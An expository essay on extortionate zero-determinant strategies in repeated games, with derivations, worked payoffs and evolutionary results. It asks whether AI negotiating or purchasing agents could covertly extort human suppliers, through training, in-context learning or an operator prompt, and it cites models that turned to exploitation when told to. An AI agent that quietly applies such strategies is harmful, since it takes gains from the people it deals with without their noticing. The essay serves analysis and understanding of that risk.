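# Could AI agents learn extortionate strategies against humans in repeated interactions?

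## Repeated games and the meaning of extortion

In game theory, an extortionate strategy is a rule for playing a repeated game that takes most of the gains from cooperation while keeping cooperation the other player's best option. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, found such rules in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the standard model of two parties who would both gain from honesty but are each tempted to cheat. A player can follow one of these rules without talking to the other player.

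Companies have begun to give software agents work that involves dealing with the same party repeatedly. According to PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026), agents already negotiate supplier contracts and close deals at scale. Shao (2026), in *AWS Marketplace lets AI agents buy software autonomously*, described a service from Amazon's cloud business that lets a company give an agent a budget and some rules and leave the buying to it. Whether such an agent could learn to extort the people it deals with depends partly on the mathematics of repeated games, partly on how people react and partly on how developers train the agent.

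### A single round

Police hold two suspects in separate cells. Each can confess or stay silent. The prosecutor's offers make confessing better for each suspect whatever the other does, although both would do better if both stayed silent than if both confessed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* traces the puzzle to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who studied it at the RAND Corporation in 1950, and the prison story to the mathematician Albert Tucker. Game theorists call silence "cooperating" and confession "defecting", and replace the prison terms with points. In each cell of the table below, the first number is the score of the player choosing the row.

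| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | R = 3, R = 3 | S = 0, T = 5 |
| **Defect** | T = 5, S = 0 | P = 1, P = 1 |

R is the reward for mutual cooperation, T the temptation to defect on a cooperator, P the punishment for mutual defection, and S the sucker's payoff for cooperating with a defector. The game is a prisoner's dilemma whenever T > R > P > S. Press and Dyson call T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0 the conventional values. These also satisfy 2R > T + S, so two players earn more together by cooperating every round (6 points a round) than by taking turns exploiting each other (5).

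Defecting earns 5 points instead of 3 if the other player cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other player defects. A *best reply* to a strategy is whatever earns the most against it, so defection is the best reply to either move. A *Nash equilibrium* is a combination of strategies in which each player's choice is a best reply to the other's, so neither gains by changing alone. The single round has exactly one, in which both players defect and earn 1 point each, even though each would earn 3 if both cooperated.

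### Why repetition helps

Flood and Dresher had colleagues play their game many times in a row, and the players seemed to grow more cooperative. John Nash objected that playing repeatedly made it a different game (recounted in *Partners and rivals in direct reciprocity*, Hilbe, Chatterjee and Nowak, 2018). In a repeated game, a player can respond to a defection in a later round.

The simplest way to do so is *tit-for-tat*, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. After every round, another follows with probability δ. Two tit-for-tat players earn 3 points a round. If one of them switches to constant defection, that player earns 5 once and 1 in every later round, for an average (weighting each round by its chance of taking place) of 5 − 4δ. This is below 3 when δ exceeds one half. A player who instead alternates between defecting and cooperating earns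 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on. That averages 5/(1 + δ), which is below 3 only when δ exceeds two thirds. With these payoffs, tit-for-tat can therefore sustain cooperation if the chance of another round is greater than two thirds. The general formulas in *Partners or rivals?* (Hilbe, Traulsen and Sigmund, 2015) give the same threshold.

The players must also not know which round is the last. If they do, both should defect in it. Neither then has anything to lose by defecting in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so both should defect from the start.

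Even when these conditions hold, they make cooperation possible without determining how the players share what it produces. A family of results known as the folk theorem establishes that, with δ high enough, almost any division can be an equilibrium, provided each player averages at least the mutual-defection payoff. For example, each player could average 3 points a round, or one could average more than 4 and the other barely more than 1. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) pooled the data from many laboratory experiments and found that people cooperate more when cooperation can be an equilibrium, but that this does not guarantee they will.

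### Strategies that remember one round

A strategy for a repeated game can depend on all earlier rounds, but much of the theory uses *memory-one strategies*, which depend only on the previous round. Apart from an opening move, such a strategy consists of four probabilities of cooperating, one for each possible outcome of the previous round. In the table, the player's own move comes first, so CD means "I cooperated, the other player defected".

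| Strategy | Rule | CC | CD | DC | DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | Cooperates whatever happens | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always defect | Defects whatever happens | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tit-for-tat | Cooperates first, then copies the other's last move | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Grim trigger | Cooperates until someone defects, then defects for good | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Win-stay lose-shift | Cooperates first, repeats a move that earned 5 or 3, changes one that earned 1 or 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

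All five strategies use only zeros and ones, whereas extortionate strategies use fractions for some of their probabilities, which makes them harder to recognise from a few rounds of play. The restriction to one round of memory is less limiting than it seems, because Press and Dyson proved that a longer memory gives a player no advantage against a memory-one opponent when the game repeats indefinitely.

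Tit-for-tat became famous by winning a computer tournament that the political scientist Robert Axelrod organised. It had the highest average score but never outscored its opponent in a match. Scoring well and outscoring the opponent are separate aims, and Hilbe, Chatterjee and Nowak classify strategies by which aim they serve. A *partner* strategy cooperates fully with a copy of itself and gives no opponent a reason to deviate, since an opponent who tries for more than 3 points a round ends up with less. A *rival* strategy never earns less than any opponent it plays.

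At the conventional payoffs, grim trigger is a partner when δ exceeds one half, and tit-for-tat is a partner when δ exceeds two thirds. Win-stay lose-shift is a borderline case even in an endless game, because a constant defector alternately earns 5 and 1 against it, which averages exactly the 3 points that cooperation would have earned. Always cooperate is neither a partner nor a rival, because anyone can exploit it. Always defect and the extortionate strategies are rivals.

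Except in the idealised case of an endless game, no strategy can be both a partner and a rival. A partner is never the first to defect, but a rival cannot cooperate first because it would then fall behind an opponent who always defects. Two rivals therefore defect against each other in every round, so extortion works only against a more accommodating opponent.

### Extortion with and without a threat

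In ordinary speech, extortion involves a demand and a threat. Paul Christiano's *Implicit extortion* (2018), an essay on a weakness of learning algorithms, distinguishes this from a form in which neither is stated. In both forms, a manipulator wants a target to do something and can hurt the target, though doing so usually harms the manipulator too. An explicit extortioner warns that harm will follow a refusal, while an implicit one says nothing and harms the target each time it fails to comply, until the target learns that failing to comply goes badly. In one of the essay's examples, a company suffers a smear campaign whenever it changes its product. Its managers may never work out whether someone is manipulating them or their customers just dislike change.

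Extortion can be profitable even when punishment costs the manipulator more than it costs the target. Suppose the manipulator demands $100 on ten occasions, and punishing a refusal costs the target $150 and the manipulator $500. A target that has learned by trial and error will pay, since $100 is less than $150, and will refuse only when it experiments, perhaps one time in ten. The manipulator collects $900, spends $500 and keeps $400. Training the target is expensive, because an untrained target refuses often. The essay's manipulator avoids this expense by rewarding payment at first and introducing the punishment once paying has become a habit. People have some defences that simple learning algorithms lack, including vindictiveness and the ability to think through the later consequences of giving in, but both depend on noticing what is going on.

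Extortion in the repeated prisoner's dilemma is of the implicit kind, because the extortioner harms her opponent just by withholding cooperation. Press and Dyson imagine a player who fixes her strategy and stops adjusting it. An opponent who keeps changing his play to raise his own score will raise hers by more, because her rule guarantees that her gain above the mutual-defection payoff of 1 is a fixed multiple of his. In one of their examples, the multiple is three. Against someone who always cooperates, that rule defects in about four rounds out of eleven, and the extortioner averages 3.73 points to the other player's 1.91. The extortion can't be recognized from a single round, since the rule cooperates eleven times in thirteen after mutual cooperation and an occasional defection looks like a lapse.

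If the opponent suspects that the extortionate player might change her rule, the situation becomes what economists call an ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a division and the other either accepts it or makes both worse off by rejecting it. Refusing hurts the opponent too, but it might lead her to offer better terms. If her rule is in fact fixed, refusing hurts him without improving the terms.

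Suppose a firm's purchasing agent orders packaging every week from a small family business. The supplier can ship promptly or fill other customers' orders first, and the agent can pay the agreed price or dispute part of the invoice. The agent pays in full most weeks but disputes something in about one week out of three. When the supplier responds by shipping late, the agent disputes invoices more often, and after a week with both a late shipment and a dispute, the agent is never the first to resume cooperating. The owner tries shipping late for a while, sees the business's income fall, and goes back to shipping on time. None of the agent's messages contains a threat. To see that the firm is keeping most of the joint gains from the trade, the owner would have to compare a year of invoices and know roughly what the arrangement is worth to the firm.

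The example leaves out the supplier's obvious remedy of finding another customer. Being able to leave makes the game different from the one in the table and less dangerous for the supplier.

Extortion can also be hard to distinguish from hard bargaining. A reader of Christiano's essay gave three cases: a shop that withholds a hamburger until the customer pays $5, someone who demands $60 not to put a lock on your storage unit, and a café where the latte gets a little worse if you don't tip. A reply in the same discussion suggested asking what happens to people who are known to pay. People known to pay traders get better offers, while people known to pay extortioners get more demands. That test seems sensible, though the latte case is still hard to classify. The mathematical definition avoids this problem because it depends only on payoffs, but it will therefore sometimes count as extortion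 what a merchant would call hard bargaining.

### How an agent could come to do it

If the purchasing agent does treat its supplier this way, the behavior could have several causes, and the remedy depends on the cause.

The agent's developer may have trained it to extort, perhaps unintentionally. Reinforcement learning strengthens behaviour that earns reward. If the reward is money saved over a long series of dealings, and the counterparts in training adapt to the agent as the packaging supplier did, then training could encode an extortionate pattern in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The agent would then behave this way with every supplier, and fixing the problem would mean changing the training.

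The agent might instead learn this while dealing with the supplier. Language models can adapt to the history in their context without any change to their weights, which is called *in-context learning*. After forty orders, the record might show that this supplier always comes back after a dispute, and an agent trying to cut costs could start to dispute more. A test made up of short interactions with strangers would not reveal this.

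The operator, the firm that deploys the agent, could also ask for extortion directly. Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, tested models released in 2024 and 2025 that had played cooperatively under neutral wording. When they added one sentence to the prompt telling the model to exploit the other agent as much as possible, all five models switched to always defect, though two did so less consistently on the opening move. This is good evidence that an operator can easily turn a cooperative model into a rival. It is weaker evidence about extortion, which is a subtler strategy. The best reply to constant defection is to defect back, which leaves both sides with 1 point a round, whereas an extortioner earns more by keeping the other player cooperating.

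These origins can also combine. An operator may ask an agent only to lower costs, and the agent may learn on its own to do so through extortion.

Applying the payoff table to the packaging business raises several separate questions, and evidence on one does little to answer the next. Does the strategy work in theory, and against what sort of opponent? Do people give in to it, or would they rather lose money than be treated unfairly? Does training produce it when nobody has programmed it? Do current models use it, either unprompted or on request? Can anyone detect and deter it? Detection is harder than the definition suggests. The definition requires a precise algebraic relationship between the probabilities of cooperating, as Knight and colleagues (2024) note in *Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, and a year of invoices gives only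 rough estimates of those probabilities.

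## How a zero-determinant strategy fixes the division of gains

A *zero-determinant strategy* is a memory-one strategy that forces a linear relation between the two players' long-run average payoffs, whatever the other player does. Each payoff depends on both players' moves, so a player can't choose the two payoffs by herself, but surprisingly she can enforce a relation between them. Extortionate strategies are one kind of zero-determinant strategy, and the multiple that an extortioner enforces is her *extortion factor*, written χ (the Greek letter chi).

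### A chain of four outcomes

X is the player with the fixed rule, and Y is her opponent. Each outcome lists X's move first, so CD means X cooperated and Y defected. If both use memory-one strategies, the probability of each outcome in the next round depends only on the outcome of this one, which makes the game a *Markov chain*. For example, if X cooperates with probability 9/13 after CC and Y with probability 1/2, one round of mutual cooperation leads to another with probability 9/26. Sixteen such probabilities, four for each starting outcome, describe the whole game. Over many rounds, the share of rounds with each outcome normally approaches a fixed value, and these shares determine the players' average scores. With the conventional payoffs, X averages 3 times the share of CC, plus 5 times the share of DC, plus the share of DD.

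Press and Dyson found a formula for averages like this one. It uses a determinant, a number calculated from a square grid of numbers, which is zero whenever one column is a multiple of another. If each of the four outcomes is assigned a number, the long-run average of those numbers is proportional to the determinant of a four-by-four grid. One column of the grid holds the four assigned numbers, another depends only on X's probabilities, and another only on Y's. X can choose her probabilities so that her column is a multiple of the column of assigned numbers. The determinant and the average are then both zero, whatever Y does. If the assigned numbers are X's gain minus three times Y's gain in each outcome, a zero average means that X's average gain is three times Y's.

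### Counting starts and stops

The determinant proof gives little sense of why the result holds. *Performance of Zero-determinant Strategies in Repeated Games without Discounting* (Ueda, 2026) uses a shorter argument, which is essentially counting. The number of times X stops cooperating and the number of times she starts can differ by at most one, because she has to start again before she can stop again.

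Write p1, p2, p3 and p4 for her probabilities of cooperating after CC, CD, DC and DD. She stops with probability 1 − p1 after CC and 1 − p2 after CD. She starts with probability p3 after DC and p4 after DD. Over a long game, stops and starts must balance on average:

(1 − p1) × CC + (1 − p2) × CD = p3 × DC + p4 × DD

Here CC, CD, DC and DD stand for the shares of rounds with each outcome. Y's moves affect these shares, but the equation holds whatever Y does. X only has to choose probabilities that turn it into an equation about payoffs.

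Suppose she wants χ = 3. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the gains above the mutual-defection payoff of 1 are as follows.

| Outcome | X's gain | Y's gain | X's gain minus 3 × Y's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC | 2 | 2 | −4 |
| CD | −1 | 4 | −13 |
| DC | 4 | −1 | 7 |
| DD | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column must average zero, which means that 4 × CC + 13 × CD = 7 × DC. This has the same form as the balance of stops and starts, so X needs chances of stopping after CC and CD and of starting after DC in the proportions 4, 13 and 7, and she must never start after DD. Dividing by 13 gives probabilities of 4/13 for stopping after CC, 1 for stopping after CD, and 7/13 for starting after DC. Her probabilities of cooperating after CC, CD, DC and DD are therefore 9/13, 0, 7/13 and 0. Experimenters later programmed computers with these four probabilities and had people play against them.

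For any payoffs and any χ above 1, the same steps give Press and Dyson's extortion formula:

- after CC: 1 − φ(χ − 1)(R − P)
- after CD: 1 − φ[(P − S) + χ(T − P)]
- after DC: φ[(T − P) + χ(P − S)]
- after DD: 0

φ (phi) can take any positive value that keeps all four probabilities between 0 and 1. The example uses 1/13, the largest possible value. Halving it gives 11/13, 1/2, 7/26 and 0, where 11/13 is the probability that X cooperates after mutual cooperation. This version enforces the same threefold relation. X could play it by tossing a coin before each round, following the original rule on heads and repeating her own last move on tails. A smaller φ makes her slower to react and the pattern harder for a casual observer to see.

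### Why giving in is the best reply

If Y always cooperates, only CC and DC can occur, and the balance becomes 4 × CC = 7 × DC. X then cooperates in 7/11 of the rounds. She earns 3 points in those and 5 in the rest, an average of 41/11, or about 3.73. Y earns 3 points in the same 7/11 and nothing in the rest, an average of 21/11, or about 1.91. Their gains above 1 are 30/11 and 10/11.

To see that Y can't do better, take three times X's payoff plus twice Y's in each outcome. The total is 15 for CC and DC, 10 for CD and 5 for DD. Now let g be Y's average gain, so that he averages 1 + g and she averages 1 + 3g. The same total is then 5 + 11g, and solving for g gives

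g = (10 − 5 × CD − 10 × DD) / 11

Y defects in the CD and DD rounds, so every defection lowers his average. Defecting on a cooperating X gets him 5 points at once but leaves him 5/11 of a point worse off over the whole game, because X cooperates less later.

The relation holds against every opponent, but the level of the scores varies a great deal. These are the long-run averages when X plays 9/13, 0, 7/13, 0:

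| Y's strategy | X's average | Y's average |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 3.73 | 1.91 |
| Toss a coin each round | 2.56 | 1.52 |
| Win-stay lose-shift | 2.36 | 1.45 |
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 1 |
| Always defect | 1 | 1 |

Tit-for-tat does as badly as constant defection because it forces the two players' average payoffs to be equal. If X's gain must also be three times Y's, both gains must be zero. Shulman (2012), in *Zero-Determinant Strategies in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, points out that tit-for-tat ends up acting like a person who understood the ultimatum and refused it.

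A player can discover the best reply without understanding any of this. A *naive learner*, for example, adjusts its play to raise its own reward and treats the other player as a fixed part of the environment. If it starts by always defecting and then cooperates once as an experiment, it gets 0 that round instead of 1. In the next round, X cooperates with probability 7/13, in which case the learner gets 5 instead of 1 if it has gone back to defecting. Over the two rounds, the learner gains an average of 15/13 points from the experiment, which encourages it to cooperate again.

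Press and Dyson showed that this first step raises the player's score only if T + S is greater than 2P, which is true of the conventional values (5 against 2). They also simulated a player who kept making small changes that raised his score against an extortioner with χ = 5. In the ten runs they plotted, and in many more they tried, he ended up cooperating fully and averaged 1.59 to the extortioner's 3.94. They did not prove that every such series of changes ends in full cooperation.

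### Why a longer memory does not help

The balance of stops and starts involves only X's rule, so X starts cooperating as often as she stops even if Y remembers a thousand rounds, changes his plan after each one or calculates far ahead. Laboratory experiments in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* confirm that the control also works against human opponents.

Press and Dyson proved separately that Y gains nothing by remembering more than the last round if X remembers only that round. After mutual cooperation, for example, Y might sometimes cooperate and sometimes defect, depending on what happened fifty rounds ago. X doesn't look that far back, so to her this variation is effectively random. Averaging over all the older rounds gives how often Y cooperates after each of the four possible outcomes of the last round. Those four frequencies are themselves a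 memory-one strategy, and if Y played it instead, both players would earn exactly what they earn now. A second proof deals in the same way with a Y who changes strategy quickly to try to keep the game from settling down.

Both proofs assume that X never changes her rule. Memory can still help Y work out that rule, which matters if she might respond to resistance. But an extortioner can be much less sophisticated than the other player, so a purchasing agent could extort a far more sophisticated supplier using four probabilities and a record of last week.

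### From fairness to extortion by degrees

Setting χ = 1 in the extortion formula, with φ at its largest value of 1/5, gives cooperation probabilities of 1, 0, 1, 0, which is tit-for-tat. Raising χ changes the rule gradually. In this table φ is always as large as possible, so X never cooperates after CD or DD. The scores are against an opponent who always cooperates.

| χ | X cooperates after CC | X cooperates after DC | X's average | Y's average |
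|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (tit-for-tat) | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 1.5 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 3.31 | 2.54 |
| 2 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 3.50 | 2.25 |
| 3 | 0.69 | 0.54 | 3.73 | 1.91 |
| 5 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 3.94 | 1.59 |
| 10 | 0.56 | 0.34 | 4.13 | 1.31 |

No mathematical threshold separates firmness from extortion. With χ = 1.1, X defects after about one in 27 mutual cooperations and takes barely more than an equal share. Anyone who wants to forbid extortion by a software agent will have to choose a threshold on other grounds.

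The table also shows that extortion mostly transfers points from Y to X. At χ = 3, a Y who cooperates fully gets 1.09 points a round less than under mutual cooperation. X gains 0.73 of that, and the remaining 0.36 is lost to both because she sometimes defects. As χ grows, X's average stays below 13/3 points a round, and Y's reward for cooperating shrinks towards zero. At χ = 10, he earns only 0.31 points a round more by cooperating fully than by always defecting, and a person might well give that up to avoid being cheated.

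The same method produces *generous* strategies, which Press and Dyson did not discuss and which Shulman credits to Alexander Stewart and Joshua Plotkin. A generous player uses the mutual-cooperation payoff of 3 as her baseline, instead of the mutual-defection payoff of 1, and makes her shortfall below 3 a fixed multiple of her opponent's. For a multiple of three, the numbers −4, −13, 7 and 0 become 0, −9, 11 and 4. Dividing by 11 gives cooperation probabilities of 1, 2/11, 1 and 4/11.

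Against someone who always defects, the generous player averages 0.69 and the defector 2.23, so she falls short of the cooperative payoff of 3 by three times as much as he does. The defector would do better to cooperate, which would earn him 3. He can't average more than that, because she would then also average more than 3, and two players can't earn more than 6 between them per round. Full cooperation is therefore the best reply to both generosity and extortion. If the other player cooperates fully, an extortioner takes the larger share of the gains, while a generous player shares them equally but takes most of the loss if he holds back.

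A third family, the *equalizers*, sets the opponent's average payoff at a chosen value between 1 and 3. Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund described such strategies in 1997, fifteen years before Press and Dyson. In Ueda's example, a player who cooperates with probabilities 2/3, 0, 2/3 and 1/3 keeps her opponent's average at 2, whatever he does. No player can fix her own average this way.

An equalizer that never changes gives the other player no reason to prefer one move over another. Press and Dyson noticed that a player could instead raise or lower her opponent's score according to some arbitrary feature of his last thousand moves, and that an opponent who adapts to his score would learn to display that feature. Researchers who study learning agents call this *opponent shaping*, which means choosing actions for their effect on what the other player learns to do.

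Chen, Wang and Fu (2022), in *The Geometry of Zero-Determinant Strategies*, put all these families into one formula with a baseline payoff, the factor χ and the number φ. A baseline of P gives extortion and a baseline of R gives generosity. Letting χ grow without limit gives the equalizers. With the conventional payoffs, their formula also yields a quick test. A memory-one strategy can be zero-determinant only if

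p4 = 1 − 3 × p1 + 2 × (p2 + p3)

The extortionate rule satisfies the equation because the right-hand side is 1 − 27/13 + 14/13 = 0, which equals its p4. Win-stay lose-shift does not satisfy it, because the right-hand side is −2 and its p4 is 1.

A trained agent would hardly ever satisfy this equation exactly, but it could still extort approximately. If each of its four probabilities is within 0.02 of the χ = 3 rule, the balance of stops and starts implies that its average gain differs from three times its opponent's by at most 0.26 points a round.

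### What the control requires

The relation concerns average gains, so X needs enough rounds for it to hold closely. Ueda's argument shows that under the χ = 3 rule, X's expected total gain never differs from three times Y's by more than 13 points, however long the game lasts. That could be as much as 1 point per round after 13 rounds, but at most 0.01 after 1,300. If X opens by defecting, her expected total gain is never less than three times Y's. The less conspicuous version of the rule, with half the φ, allows a difference of up to 26 points. These figures are expected values, and the results of any single game will vary by chance.

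Ueda's result is stronger than the earlier ones for endless games, which assumed that the long-run averages converge. An opponent can prevent this by alternating between cooperation and defection in longer and longer stretches, but the bound of 13 points still holds.

When the game may end after any round, Ichinose and Masuda (2017), in *Zero-determinant strategies in finitely repeated games*, found that the extortioner must defect in the first round and can never be the first to cooperate. With the conventional payoffs, extortion is possible only if the chance of another round, δ, is above one half, which is also the threshold at which grim trigger can sustain cooperation.

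Each extortion factor also has its own threshold for δ. For χ = 3 it is 9/13, or an average of 3.25 rounds per game. Milder extortion needs longer games, averaging 4.5 rounds for χ = 2 and 7 for χ = 1.5. This is partly because the opening defection puts the extortioner ahead, and she needs later rounds to reduce her lead to a small multiple. She must also adjust the rule to the length of the game by dividing each probability by δ. For χ = 3 and δ = 0.9, she cooperates with probability 10/13 after CC instead of 9/13. In games this short, the threefold relation appears only as an average over many games, so it matters more to an agent that deals with hundreds of suppliers than to any one of them.

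A player using the strategy must also see the other player's moves accurately. *Conditions for the existence of zero-determinant strategies under observation errors* (Mamiya, Miyagawa and Ichinose, 2021) analyses a game in which each player sometimes mistakes cooperation for defection or the reverse. In one example, with payoffs of 1.5, 1, 0 and −0.5, control is possible without errors when δ is at least about 1/3. The minimum δ rises to about 0.42 if players misread one move in ten and about 0.83 if they misread three in ten, and control is impossible if they misread more than one in three.

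An extortioner who misreads a defection as cooperation will sometimes reward it. Even a constant defector then earns slightly more than the mutual-defection payoff, so the extortioner can't hold the baseline at exactly that level. In an endless game where players misread 5% of moves and the conventional payoffs are the expected ones, the formulas of Mamiya and colleagues give a lowest baseline of about 1.19 instead of 1 for χ = 3. A victim who cooperates fully then averages 2.02 instead of 1.91, and the extortioner 3.66 instead of 3.73. A modest amount of noise thus protects the victim very little. In the packaging example, the purchasing agent could blame the supplier for some delays that were the courier's fault and still take most of the gains.

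Finally, the formula contains all four payoffs, so X has to know what each outcome is worth to Y as well as to herself. A real purchasing agent would have to estimate the supplier's costs. If its estimate were wrong, it would still enforce a linear relation between the payoffs it had assumed, but the true gains might not be in the ratio it intended. This seems a more serious obstacle to exact extortion in commerce than the number of rounds.

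### Beyond two moves and a fixed game

Most dealings offer more than two choices. For example, a buyer can dispute 2% or 40% of an invoice. McAvoy and Hauert (2016), in *Autocratic strategies for iterated games with arbitrary action spaces*, showed that the same control is possible when players can cooperate to any degree. In their main example, each player decides how much to give in every round, and a gift is worth more to the receiver than to the giver.

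Suppose each unit given costs the giver 1 and is worth 3 to the recipient, and the game has no end. For χ = 3, the formula tells the extortioner to give back 60% of what she last received. If her partner gives one unit each round, he loses 1 and receives 0.6 units worth 1.8, a net gain of 0.8. She receives 3 and loses 0.6, a net gain of 2.4, which is three times his. The rule involves no randomness and looks like ordinary stinginess.

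She can achieve the same thing by giving either the maximum or nothing, even though her partner has infinitely many levels to choose from. The size of his last gift then sets the probability that she gives the maximum, so she must know how to respond to every amount he might give. The patience required is similar to that in the two-move game, and for these numbers δ must be at least 0.6. Pan, Hao and colleagues (2015), in *Zero-Determinant Strategies in Iterated Public Goods Game*, found that one member of a sufficiently small group can also fix the total payoff of all the others.

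Game theorists use a *stochastic game* to model changing circumstances, such as moving prices or low stocks. Its payoffs depend on a state that can change from round to round. *Unilateral incentive alignment in two-agent stochastic games* (McAvoy, Sehwag and colleagues, 2025) proves that one player can enforce a linear relation in these games too, under a certain condition. Roughly, she must be able to keep track of any departure from the relation and offset it, on average, by what she does later. In an ordinary repeated game she can do this in the next round, but in a stochastic game she may have to wait through several rounds in which nothing is at stake.

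They also turned the condition into a learning algorithm. One neural network chooses the agent's moves, another keeps the accounts, and training reduces how far the two networks violate the condition. In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, an agent trained against 100 randomly chosen opponents to equalize payoffs learned a strategy very close to tit-for-tat. It also succeeded in a two-state version. In a game with three levels of giving, the researchers asked for a generous relation that no strategy can enforce exactly. The agent still learned a strategy that made moderate cooperation the opponent's best choice, which was the most efficient outcome for the pair.

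All these games were small enough to list every state, and McAvoy and colleagues expect engineering difficulties in richer ones. They set out to promote fairness, and they tested equal or generous divisions as targets. But the designer sets the target with three numbers, and other values of those numbers describe extortion. A designer who wanted an extortionate agent could try the same procedure, although the published tests don't guarantee that it would work for every extortion factor or every game. An agent trained only to earn as much as possible has no such target, and would learn extortion only if it found extortion more profitable than the alternatives.

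## When theory says extortion pays

With the conventional payoffs, an extortioner never scores less than her opponent, but in a tournament she can finish below players who lose most of their matches. Alexander Stewart and Joshua Plotkin ran a computer tournament in the style of Axelrod's that included an extortionate strategy and a generous one. The extortionate strategy won many matches but scored badly, while the generous one scored well despite winning few. Dyson picked this out as the tournament's main result in Press and Dyson's online discussion, *On "Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Contains Strategies That Dominate Any Evolutionary Opponent"* (2012).

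### Winning each match and earning less

Suppose players in a large group meet at random, and each either extorts with χ = 3 or plays win-stay lose-shift. The table shows the row player's long-run average payoff.

| | Meets an extortioner | Meets win-stay lose-shift |
|---|---|---|
| **Extortioner** | 1 | 2.36 |
| **Win-stay lose-shift** | 1.45 | 3 |

The extortioner beats win-stay lose-shift by 2.36 to 1.45 whenever they meet. But win-stay lose-shift has the higher number in both columns, so a player earns more with it against either type. If people copy those who earn more, extortion will die out, even in a group that starts with almost all extortioners.

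Extortioners do badly against each other because each one's rule sets her gain at a multiple of the other's, and both rules can hold only if both gains are zero.

In *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything*, Adami and Hintze (2013) concluded that no extortionate strategy is *evolutionarily stable*. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if, once everyone uses it, a few newcomers with a different strategy can't do better. Extortionate strategies fail this test because a newcomer who gives in to the extortioners earns more than the 1 point they get from each other. Adami and Hintze also followed an equalizer that held every opponent to 2 points. It beat win-stay lose-shift by about 2.45 to 2 in each match but still died out, even when it made up 90% of the population at the start.

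Extortioners could avoid this by recognising each other. If the extortioner in the table cooperated with other extortioners and extorted everyone else, she would out-earn win-stay lose-shift once extortioners made up more than about 29% of the group. Adami and Hintze expect this advantage to be short-lived, because other players can evolve to fake the recognition signal or use signals of their own.

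Extortion is also harder to sustain in larger groups. In a group of two, being ahead of the opponent is the same as being ahead of everyone. As the group grows, the extortioner's lead over any one opponent matters less, and what other players earn from each other matters more. In *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance*, Hilbe, Nowak and Traulsen (2013) showed that in a group of N players, an extortionate strategy can resist slightly more accommodating newcomers only if χ is greater than N − 1. That is possible in a group of four, but in a group of 100 the extortioner would have to demand more than 99 times her opponent's gain, which leaves the opponent almost no reason to cooperate.

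Extortion can still help cooperation get started. A lone win-stay lose-shift player among constant defectors averages half a point because it keeps trying to cooperate, while the defectors get 1 point from each other. A lone extortioner also gets 1 point, so extortion can spread among the defectors by chance. Once it has, win-stay lose-shift can take over, as the table shows. Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund found this sequence in the simulations in *Evolution of extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma games* (2013), where extortioners were never the most common type. When Hilbe, Nowak and Traulsen barred extortionate strategies from their own simulations, average payoffs fell at every population size they tried, and large populations hardly ever reached cooperation.

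### When generosity takes over

Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, asked which zero-determinant strategies survive in a population where players tend to copy higher scorers. They used the *donation game*, a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating means giving up some payoff so that the other player gains more. They called a strategy robust if no newcomer is more likely to take over than it would be by luck alone.

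Only generous strategies passed, and only those that were not too generous. In a population of N players, the generous player's shortfall from the mutual-cooperation payoff can be at most (2N − 1)/(N + 1) times her opponent's. This limit is 1.25 for three players and 1.97 for 100, and it approaches 2 as the population grows. A newcomer who sometimes defects earns less than the cooperative payoff against the generous majority, while generous players lose even more when they meet the newcomer. Over the course of a possible takeover in a large population, the newcomer's shortfall counts about twice as much as the generous players', so a generous player can safely lose up to twice as much as the opponent. The generous strategy with a factor of three, described earlier, is therefore too forgiving to be safe in a population of any size.

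Stewart and Plotkin also proved that, with more than two players, some robust generous strategy can displace any zero-determinant strategy with a baseline below full cooperation. In their simulations, populations of 100 moved from extortion to generosity. When they allowed all memory-one strategies, populations spent over 100 times longer near the robust generous ones than expected by chance. The exact limits assume that differences in score only slightly affect who copies whom. In very small populations, the result reversed and extortioners were common.

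All this applies to a single population whose members play against each other. That might describe a market in which firms copy one another's most profitable agents and the agents deal mainly among themselves. A purchasing agent that deals only with human suppliers never plays against its own strategy, so these arguments don't apply to it.

### The advantage of adapting slowly

Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund also studied games between two separate populations, such as buyers and sellers. Extortioners on one side then meet only players from the other side, who do best by giving in. But an extortioner with χ = 3 averages 3.73 points against someone who always cooperates, and she could get 5 by always defecting. She keeps her 3.73 only if she adapts slowly. If she adapts quickly, she will switch to defecting. Her victim, now getting nothing, will start defecting too, and both will end up with 1.

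In one simulation of 40 hosts, each with 20 symbionts (organisms living on or in it), all the hosts and symbionts began by cooperating. When both sides evolved at the same rate, both ended up always defecting. When the symbionts evolved 200 times faster, they gained at first by defecting, but the hosts then evolved extortionate strategies and the symbionts learned to cooperate. The hosts' final gains were more than ten times as large as the symbionts'. Biologists call it the Red King effect when the slower side of an evolutionary race wins.

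Press and Dyson's extortioner is the extreme case because she never adapts. *Autocratic strategies in Cournot oligopoly game* (2025) reports that later work showed such strategies can force an adaptive player to cooperate unconditionally. Learning algorithms can also learn to exploit adaptive players, as *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024) found with agents trained against naive learners.

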